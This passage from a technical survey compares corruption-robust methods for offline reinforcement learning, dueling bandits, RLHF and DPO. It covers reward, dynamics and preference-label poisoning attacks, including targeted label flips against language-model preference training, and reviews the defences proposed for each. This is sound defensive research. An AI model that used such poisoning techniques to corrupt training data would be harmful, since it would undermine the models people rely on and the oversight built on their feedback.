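- The adversarial reward attack multiplied the reward by −3 or −5.
- The adversarial dynamics attack moved the next state, within limits, to where a previously trained Q-function gave a low value.

The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over ten random seeds, of the total reward that the learned policies earned in 1,000 steps of the clean simulator. SAC-N is another ensemble method without weights.

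| Task | Attack | UWMSG | MSG | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random reward | 7,300 ± 169 | 4,340 ± 3,959 | 7,358 ± 165 |
| HalfCheetah | Random dynamics | 1,425 ± 1,660 | 213 ± 793 | −66 ± 170 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial reward | 1,017 ± 504 | 243 ± 339 | −56 ± 24 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial dynamics | 4,144 ± 1,438 | −87 ± 1,056 | −247 ± 105 |
| Walker2d | Random reward | 2,190 ± 603 | 539 ± 535 | −4 ± 1 |
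| Walker2d | Random dynamics | 2,279 ± 706 | 2,123 ± 822 | −3 ± 1 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial reward | 1,433 ± 592 | 606 ± 311 | 10 ± 22 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial dynamics | 946 ± 300 | 506 ± 176 | −5 ± 1 |
| Hopper | Random reward | 2,021 ± 889 | 1,600 ± 815 | 179 ± 114 |
| Hopper | Random dynamics | 2,116 ± 619 | 1,553 ± 533 | 4 ± 2 |
| Hopper | Adversarial reward | 751 ± 73 | 651 ± 58 | 112 ± 63 |
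| Hopper | Adversarial dynamics | 931 ± 228 | 718 ± 204 | 4 ± 2 |

UWMSG averaged 2,212.8 and MSG 1,083.6, which Ye and colleagues report as a 104% improvement. This figure depends heavily on HalfCheetah, where rewards can be several times higher than in the other tasks. HalfCheetah accounts for 68% of the total gain, and its adversarial dynamics case alone accounts for 31%. Without HalfCheetah, the improvement is 53%.

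UWMSG did better than MSG in all 12 cases, but its gains on Walker2d with random dynamics and Hopper with random rewards are no larger than about one standard error. Tuning μ may also have contributed to the gains. If μ made no difference for Hopper with random rewards, and the authors reported the best of five settings, each tested on ten seeds, luck alone would raise the reported average by about 330 points. The reported gain is 421. For HalfCheetah with adversarial dynamics, the same calculation gives about 530 points, far less than the gain of 4,232.

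SAC-N did slightly better than UWMSG on HalfCheetah with random rewards, though the difference is within the noise. MSG's large standard deviation suggests that some of its runs succeeded and others failed, so here the weights may have corrected an instability that SAC-N did not have. But SAC-N earned less than 200 in each of the other 11 cases, so an ensemble alone does not protect against corruption.

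### How hard were the attacks?

The reward attacks were less targeted than those the theory allows. They corrupted records at random, which changed the average reward by the same factor everywhere. Multiplying 20% of the rewards by −3 leaves an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 times the true reward, so the best policy still looks best on average. The learner mainly has to cope with a weak signal and a lot of noise. An adversary trying to hide the best action would falsify rewards only in records where that action was taken. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an attack with a fixed budget does much more damage if it distributes the budget over the whole dataset according to where corruption is most harmful, rather than uniformly.

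The attacks falsified a fixed share of the records, which is more corruption than the theory can handle. At that level, the corruption term in CR-PEVI's bound does not shrink with more data. The experiment therefore tests whether weighting is useful but does not test the bound.

### RIQL: imitation and a different loss

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) also corrupted the recorded states and actions. They found that, among existing methods, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) withstood most attacks best. Its policy imitates the actions in the log, giving more weight to those that seem better than usual. With a typical setting, an action with an estimated advantage of 2 might count e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. A false Q-value can change how strongly the policy imitates a logged action, but IQL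 never searches for actions outside the log, whose values the Q-function may overestimate.

IQL still did badly when next states were corrupted, because some regression targets then took extreme values. The new method, Robust IQL (RIQL), makes three changes. It rescales the states to a common range. It trains several Q-networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates, which lowers the estimated value of actions the networks disagree about and makes the policy imitate those actions less. Finally, it replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones.

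In gradient training, the Huber loss has the same effect as multiplying each squared error by min(1, δ/|error|), where δ is the point at which the loss becomes linear. This factor has the same form as an uncertainty weight, with the prediction error in place of the uncertainty. When Yang and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time, removing the Huber loss did the most harm.

### TRACER: weighting by entropy

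TRACER, from *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), keeps RIQL's imitation step and Huber loss. Its networks predict a distribution of future rewards for each action instead of a single number. It uses the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence about that distribution through variational Bayesian inference, which approximates what data imply about an unknown quantity. TRACER then measures the distribution's spread by its entropy H and multiplies part of the loss by 1/exp(H), so the weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 when H rises by 1.

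To check this measure, the researchers compared batches of 32 corrupted and 32 clean records. As training went on, the corrupted records increasingly had higher entropy than the clean ones. TRACER also performed better with the entropy weights than without them. But entropy reflects noise in the rewards as well as a lack of data, so this result does not directly support the uncertainty weights in the theory.

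### The same attacks on all the methods

The TRACER paper also provides the most direct comparison of these methods with UWMSG. It uses the same three robots but corrupts 30% of the records in each log, with noise of up to one standard deviation for the random attacks. The table averages the published scores over the three tasks. Scores are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, which keeps HalfCheetah from dominating the average. Behavior cloning imitates the log and ignores rewards and next states.

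| Corruption | Behavior cloning | MSG | UWMSG | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, rewards | 23.8 | 20.3 | 52.8 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| Random, next states | 23.8 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Adversarial, rewards | 23.8 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 57.8 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Adversarial, next states | 23.8 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| All four parts of the record, random and adversarial | 16.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 | 24.5 |

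The weights help a great deal against random false rewards and somewhat against adversarial ones. They do not help against false next states, where UWMSG does worse than behavior cloning. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, UWMSG had an advantage under every dynamics attack. That experiment's random dynamics attack on Hopper and Walker2d changed a third as many records, each by half as much.

The scores also roughly suggest that how the policy learns and the choice of loss function matter more in these tests than UWMSG's weights. Over all 12 combinations of task and corrupted element, the weights raise MSG's average from 17.0 to 27.5 under random corruption and from 13.7 to 17.5 under adversarial corruption. Plain IQL, which has no special defense, averages 43.6 and 33.1, respectively. RIQL, which makes three changes to IQL, averages 60.0 and 56.2, and TRACER averages 61.1 and 58.1.

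This comparison rests on only four seeds, and the scores for MSG, IQL and RIQL under single attacks are identical to those in the RIQL paper, so the runs with and without weights may come from different batches. It also does not include IQL with UWMSG's weights, which would show whether the weights improve a stronger method. Another useful control would be UWMSG with its weights shuffled among the observations. If the shuffled weights worked as well as the original ones, the benefit would not come from identifying uncertain observations.

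### Doing without a Q-function

A Decision Transformer treats the log as text to continue. It reads a sequence of recent states and actions, together with the total reward still to come, and predicts the next action. It has no Q-function, so a false next state cannot distort earlier values through backward regression. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, made three changes to produce a Robust Decision Transformer:

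1. During training, it randomly switches off some of the internal features that represent each input, so that the network does not rely on any single one.
2. It weights each prediction error by exp(−b·error²). With b = 1, an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gets 0.02.
3. It replaces recorded actions and rewards in the dataset with its own predictions when the error is exceptionally large.

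Xu and colleagues tested the methods on small datasets, with only 10% of the trajectories for the three robots and 1% for the robotic hand tasks. Under random corruption, the average scores were 57.8 for the robust Decision Transformer, 45.1 for the ordinary Decision Transformer, 31.1 for behavior cloning, 29.3 for RIQL and 3.5 for UWMSG.

UWMSG's score does not show that its weights failed, because the comparison does not include MSG, the same method without the weights. CQL, another value-based method without such weights, scored only 3.8, so this kind of value learning may work poorly on small datasets. Using a transformer as the policy network improved RIQL but not UWMSG. Weighting by prediction error helped the Decision Transformer and raised the average for behavior cloning from 31.1 to 33.7.

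### Methods and benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have changed the training procedure or the data instead of the sample weights. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, suspect that corruption leads training to fragile solutions, where a small change in the network's parameters greatly increases the loss. Sharpness-aware minimization first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favors solutions whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

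With corrupted states or a mixture of corruptions, it raised IQL's average from 34.5 to 44.4 under random attacks and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial ones. RIQL's average rose from 34.0 to 39.5 and from 38.2 to 40.1, respectively. RIQL's score fell in 4 of 12 cases, although Xu and Chen call the improvement consistent. Each result comes from three seeds, and Xu and Chen tuned the size of the move for each task and type of attack.

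*ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean the dataset before learning starts. After this cleaning, ordinary algorithms did better than their robust variants in most cases.

A robotics experiment gives further evidence for weighting, though not for weighting by uncertainty. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives more weight to training samples whose recorded actions have distinctive consequences. When the data had several kinds of corruption at once, ordinary training lost 12.9 percentage points of performance on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, while weighted training lost 6.8. On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, ordinary training lost 17.8 points and weighted training lost 9.8.

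The best method can also depend on the task and the amount of corruption. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. The paper's own method did best at every corruption level on a task with a robot arm and a cube. In a maze, an older method called ReBRAC did better under milder corruption but worse at 40%.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark of robust reinforcement learning, tests 17 algorithms under 273 kinds of disturbance. But it concerns changes that occur after training, and its table of methods does not include UWMSG, RIQL, TRACER or the Robust Decision Transformer, so it does not settle how these defenses compare.

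## Does weighting also protect against false preference labels and heavy-tailed noise?

So far the learner has received a number for each action, but many systems instead ask people which of two options they prefer. The bookshop could show each visitor two books and record which one they pick. In this problem, called a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two actions per round and observes only which one wins. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) adapts uncertainty weights to this setting.

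### Comparisons with flipped labels

Each book still has an unknown reward ⟨θ\*, x⟩, but the shop never observes it. A visitor prefers book a to book b with probability g(⟨θ\*, x_a − x_b⟩), where g is an increasing link function, usually the logistic curve g(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). With the logistic curve, visitors prefer a book whose reward is 1 higher than another's 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher 95% of the time.

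A strong adversary sees the two books and the visitor's true answer, then decides whether to flip the label. The budget C is the number of flips. Every flip changes a label by exactly 1, so the number of corrupted rounds equals the total size of the corruption. Regret counts the loss from both books, compared with showing the best book twice.

The algorithm is called RCDB, for robust contextual dueling bandits. Let v_t = x_a − x_b be the difference between the features of the two books in round t, and let μ be the smallest slope of g over all possible reward differences. In each round, RCDB does the following:

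1. It computes the matrix Σ_t = λI + μ(w₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + w_{t−1}v_{t−1}v_{t−1}ᵀ).
2. It estimates the coefficients by weighted maximum likelihood. The estimate θ_t solves λθ + w₁(g(⟨θ, v₁⟩) − o₁)v₁ + … + w_{t−1}(g(⟨θ, v_{t−1}⟩) − o_{t−1})v_{t−1} = 0, where o_i is 1 if the first book appeared to win and 0 otherwise.
3. It chooses the pair with the largest ⟨θ_t, x_a + x_b⟩ + β‖x_a − x_b‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}.
4. It gives the comparison the weight w_t = min(1, α/‖v_t‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}).

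A comparison provides information only about the difference between two books, so its weight depends on the uncertainty of that difference. If Σ_t has entries 100 for crime novels and 4 for poetry, comparing a crime novel with a poetry book has an uncertainty of √(1/100 + 1/4) ≈ 0.51. With α = 0.1, the comparison's weight is about 0.2. Once the shop is sure which book is best, it can show that book twice, which adds no regret but also gives no information.

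A flip changes o_i by 1, so it moves the estimate by at most w_i‖v_i‖_{Σ_t⁻¹} ≤ α, and C flips add at most αC to the confidence radius. The noise contributes about √(d/μ). With α = √d/(C√μ), the two parts have the same order, and the rest of the proof for CW-OFUL carries over. The regret is

Õ( (d√T + dC)/μ ).

If C is unknown, the learner can use a guess of √T, as CW-OFUL does.

### Why the slope matters

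When almost everyone prefers one of two books, the label gives little information about how much better that book is. The slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 at a winning probability of 50% but only 0.0099 at 99%. If θ\* has length at most B and feature vectors have length at most 1, rewards can differ by up to 2B. Then 1/μ is 2 + e^{2B} + e^{−2B}, which is about 9.5 for B = 1 and 405 for B = 3.

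Di and colleagues prove that the factor 1/μ is unavoidable for some link functions. Their lower bound, Ω((d√T + dC)/μ), uses a link function with slope μ everywhere. For the corruption term, they adapt the hidden-book example. The adversary replaces the label with a coin toss in the first C comparisons that include the good book. Each round compares only two books, so after Cd/4 rounds at least half of the books have appeared fewer than C times.

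The proof obtains the factor 1/μ by rescaling the problem so that the labels stay the same while the rewards grow, which makes the feature vectors longer than the upper bound allows. But the same factor arises when rewards stay within a fixed range. If the good book wins 75% of its comparisons, the adversary must flip one comparison in four to make the result look like a coin toss, so a budget of 100 flips lasts for about 400 comparisons. If the book wins only 51%, one flip in a hundred is enough, and the same budget lasts for about 10,000 comparisons.

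The logistic curve is flat only where the rewards are far apart. A learner that has found the good books mostly compares them with each other, and there the slope is close to 0.25. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, uses its error bars to find a lower limit on the slope for each pair it chooses, and replaces μ with this limit when it computes the exploration bonus. Its regret is

Õ( dB^{1.5}√T + dBC/μ + d²B²(1/μ² + B/μ) ).

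The corruption term still contains 1/μ, because a strong adversary can reserve its label flips for comparisons where one option is strongly preferred. The last term does not grow with T, but it can be very large. The table shows the terms that remain without corruption for d = 5 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Term | B = 1 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RCDB, d√T/μ | 48,000 | 2.0 million |
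| RCDB-S, part that grows with T | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| RCDB-S, fixed part | 2,500 | 37 million |

With B = 3, the clean part of the bound for RCDB-S becomes the smaller one only after about 350 million rounds.

Di and colleagues tested RCDB in a simulation with 5 features, 32 actions, 2,000 rounds and 45 flips. They tried four attacks:

- flipping the first 45 labels;
- flipping labels at random;
- flipping only labels that agreed with the true ranking;
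- making one chosen bad action win every comparison.

RCDB did better on average over ten runs than three earlier algorithms, even though the researchers had tuned those three for each attack. The most informative comparison is with MaxPairUCB, which chooses pairs by the same rule but does not use weights.

### Several imperfect raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare longer stretches of behavior, such as two trajectories or two answers from a language model, and the learner looks for a policy that they would prefer.

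Shi and colleagues study the case in which M raters judge every pair. Each rater has their own probabilities of preferring one trajectory to the other, and these may differ from the ideal probabilities by at most C in total over T episodes. The algorithm uses uncertainty weights modeled on those of He and colleagues. With linear rewards and known transitions, its regret is

Õ( d√(T/M) + dC ),

measured in the probability of beating a fixed reference policy. As mentioned earlier, a learner that ignores the errors can have regret of order C√T.

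Adding raters averages out random noise but not errors the raters share, so it helps only while C is below about √(T/M). With 10,000 episodes and C = 50, adding raters stops helping at about four. A lower bound of order max(√(T/M), C) shows that both terms are necessary, though it does not match the upper bound's dependence on d.

If the learner must also estimate the transitions, the bound gains a term of order √(d³H²T), where d is now the number of transition features. This term doesn't shrink with M, because all raters judge the same trajectories. When the two models have similar numbers of features, it is at least as large as the term for learning preferences, so additional raters make little difference to the total.

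The theory also helps less with lasting bias than with occasional errors. If a rater's probabilities are off by one percentage point in every episode, C is T/100. The bound then grows in proportion to T, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

### When the worst outcomes matter most

A shop may care more about its worst visits than about the average one. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level ρ is the average reward over the worst fraction ρ of outcomes, so with ρ = 0.2 it is the average over the worst fifth of visits. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses the weights from RCDB to learn a policy with a high CVaR.

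In each episode, a rater compares the learner's trajectory once with a fixed reference trajectory, and a strong adversary may flip up to C labels in total. If the transitions are known and the whole trajectory's reward is bounded, the regret is

Õ( (d/μ)√(T/ρ) + dC/(μρ) ).

A trajectory in the worst fifth counts five times as much in CVaR as in an ordinary average, so a false label about it can do up to five times as much damage. The clean term increases only by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2. With ρ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average and the rate is the same as for RCDB.

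Learning unknown transitions among S states with A actions adds (H/ρ)(SA + S√(AT)) to the bound. The adversary may flip only labels, not transitions. Both guarantees also assume that the learner can solve its optimistic planning problem exactly.

Ni and Lai compared their method with an unweighted one that widens its confidence radius by C/√λ. Their test problem had two steps, nine possible controllers and four final outcomes. The table shows the range of average regret under four attacks like those used to test RCDB, with 6,000 episodes, C = 20 and ρ = 0.2.

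| Transitions | With weights | Without weights, wider radius |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,600–2,700 | 5,370–5,500 |
| Unknown | 3,560–3,630 | 5,940–6,030 |

With known transitions, the weighted method did better than the unweighted one in all ten paired trials under every attack. Both methods' confidence sets contained the true values throughout every trial, but the unweighted method may have explored more than it needed to. The argument that gave OFUL a radius of √d + √C also works here, so an allowance of √(C/μ) is enough. This is smaller than C/√λ when C exceeds λ/μ. An experiment with the smaller allowance would show how much of the improvement comes from the weights.

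A third method ignored corruption, and it could have lower regret than the protected methods even when its confidence set missed the true values. When the attack flipped only correct labels and the transitions were known, the set contained the true values throughout 8 of 10 trials at C = 60 and in none at C = 80. With unknown transitions, coverage had already fallen to 8 of 10 trials at C = 40 and to none at C = 60.

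A learner can still make good decisions with an invalid confidence set if it ranks the right policy first, and a small set keeps it from exploring the others. But if the false data reverse the ranking, as in the earlier attack that deletes every click on the best book, regret can grow in proportion to T. Low regret over 6,000 episodes of one simulation doesn't rule this out in other settings.

### Defences that use other estimators

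Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without first fitting a reward model. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) protect DPO by removing or down-weighting pairs, but they do not use uncertainty to choose which ones.

They study a model in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e^⟨θ, x⟩, where x describes the prompt and answer. Flipping a label shifts the gradient for that pair by a fixed multiple of v, the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current value of θ. The learner can therefore compute, before training starts, how far each flip would shift the gradient. Trim-K removes the C pairs whose flips would shift it most. A softer version keeps these pairs but reduces their weight.

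The length of v does not reflect how much other data the learner has. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ only in politeness, each with length 1, and a single pair differs only in accuracy, with length 0.5. Flipping the accuracy label would reverse all the evidence about accuracy, while flipping one politeness label would hardly matter. Uncertainty weights would reduce the influence of the accuracy pair, whereas Trim-K would start by removing politeness pairs.

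Yang and colleagues prove that, for any set of at most C flips, the gradient stays close to that of DPO on clean data. Let δ be the largest possible shift among the pairs that remain, and S the sum of the C largest shifts in the whole dataset of n pairs. The explicit bound on the gradient error is

(S + Cδ)/n + Cδ/(n − C).

The first part covers the bias from removing genuine pairs, and the second covers the flips that survive. Dividing the bound by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on the error in the final coefficients. This guarantee is weak when some direction has little data, as accuracy does in the example, because the curvature is then small. Without any defense, flips can change the gradient by at most S/n, which is never more than the explicit bound for Trim-K. The bound therefore limits the damage but does not prove that trimming helps.

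In experiments on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of human choices between texts, the attacker flipped 30% of the labels. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the learned policy was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest possible shifts, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. Trim-K is unusually well suited to this attack because it removes exactly the pairs that the attacker flips.

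The gain was smaller against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen policy. Adding trimming to a penalty on large changes to the coefficients reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. With fewer flipped labels, the loss of genuine data from trimming could outweigh the benefit.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider a fixed dataset of comparisons for several players with different goals. An adversary may replace a fraction ε of the records, including the trajectories, so uncertainty weights would depend on data the adversary controls, as they would with forged states and actions in an ordinary log. The method instead fits the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out observations that fit poorly, and estimates future rewards by robust regression.

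The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The Nash gap is the total that the players could gain by such changes, added up over the players. The proved bounds depend on the coverage of the clean data:

- If the data cover every direction, the part of the Nash gap due to corruption is almost proportional to ε.
- If the data cover only an equilibrium and the policies that result when one player departs from it, this part is of order √ε. For ε = 1%, √ε is 0.1, ten times as large as ε.

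Neither method is fast enough to be practical. Nika and colleagues obtain the √ε rate in quasi-polynomial time (slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential) for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their choices.

### Noise with rare extreme values

Genuine rewards can also be extreme. The earlier guarantees assume sub-Gaussian noise, an assumption that suits clicks but not the amount a customer spends. Suppose 99% of orders for a book come from individuals and are worth $10, while 1% come from libraries and are worth $1,000. The average order is worth $19.90. After 50 orders, the shop has most likely seen no library orders and estimates the average at $10. If it has seen one, it estimates about $30.

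Uncertainty weights do not solve this problem, because they ignore the size of the order. A Huber loss, as in RIQL, does limit extreme values. A learner can combine it with weights for both variance and uncertainty by computing a single scale for each observation:

σ² = max( ν², uncertainty/α ),

where ν is the standard deviation of the noise. It divides the prediction error by σ to get z, then applies a Huber loss that becomes linear when |z| exceeds a limit τ. In the fitting equations, this has the same effect as giving the squared error the weight

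min( 1/ν², α/uncertainty ) · min( 1, τ/|z| ).

The learner can compute the first factor before it sees the reward, while the second depends on how surprising the reward is. With ν = 1, α = 0.1, τ = 3 and a prediction error of 20, a familiar book with an uncertainty of 0.05 has σ² = 1 and z = 20, so the weight is 1 × 3/20 = 0.15. An unfamiliar book with an uncertainty of 0.5 has σ² = 5 and z ≈ 8.9, so the weight is 0.2 × 3/8.9 ≈ 0.07.

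The combination still protects against corruption. In the fitting equations, a falsification of size c changes the limited error by at most |c|/σ. This change is multiplied by the scaled vector, whose length is uncertainty/σ, so its effect is at most |c|·uncertainty/σ² ≤ α|c|. The total effect is again at most αC.

The limit τ must not be too low. If the shop counted every order above $100 as $100, it would estimate an average of $10.90 however many orders it received. The limit should therefore rise as data accumulate. Suppose the noise has a finite average of |noise|^p for some p between 1 and 2, and the learner averages n rewards clipped at τ. Clipping adds a bias of order τ^{1−p}, and the random error is of order √(τ^{2−p}/n). Setting τ = n^{1/p} makes both of order n^{−(p−1)/p}. Adding these errors over T rounds gives regret of order T^{1/p}.

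With finite variance, p is 2 and the rate is the usual √T. With p = 1.5, the rate is T^{2/3}. After a million rounds, T^{2/3} is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

Tani and Futami's 2026 algorithm for linear bandits takes a similar approach, and its regret has separate terms for noise and corruption. The regret is of order d√T + dC when the noise has finite variance, and of order d·T^{1/p} when there is no corruption. The algorithm updates its estimate using only the newest observation, so the computation per round does not grow over time.

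Kim and colleagues, also in 2026, treat generalized linear bandits, in which the expected reward is g(⟨θ\*, x⟩). Their algorithm also has a constant cost per round. Let s_t be the slope of g at the best action in round t, and let ν_t² describe the noise level, with ν_t² = 1 for clicks. Apart from a term that does not grow with T, the regret is

Õ( d√(ν₁²s₁ + … + ν_T²s_T) + dC/μ ).

If the curve is logistic and the best book's click rate is 1% in every round, each slope is about 0.01 and the first term is about a tenth of d√T. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same first term and a corruption term of dC, so the factor 1/μ may be avoidable. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for dueling bandits, because regret there is measured in the underlying rewards ⟨θ\*, x⟩ rather than in observable quantities such as click rates.

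In the earlier shop example, with ten features, click rates from 1% to 50% and C = 1,000, the corruption term is about 1 million, compared with 6.4 million for CR-Eluder-UCB. Even 1 million is too large for a useful guarantee over a million visitors.
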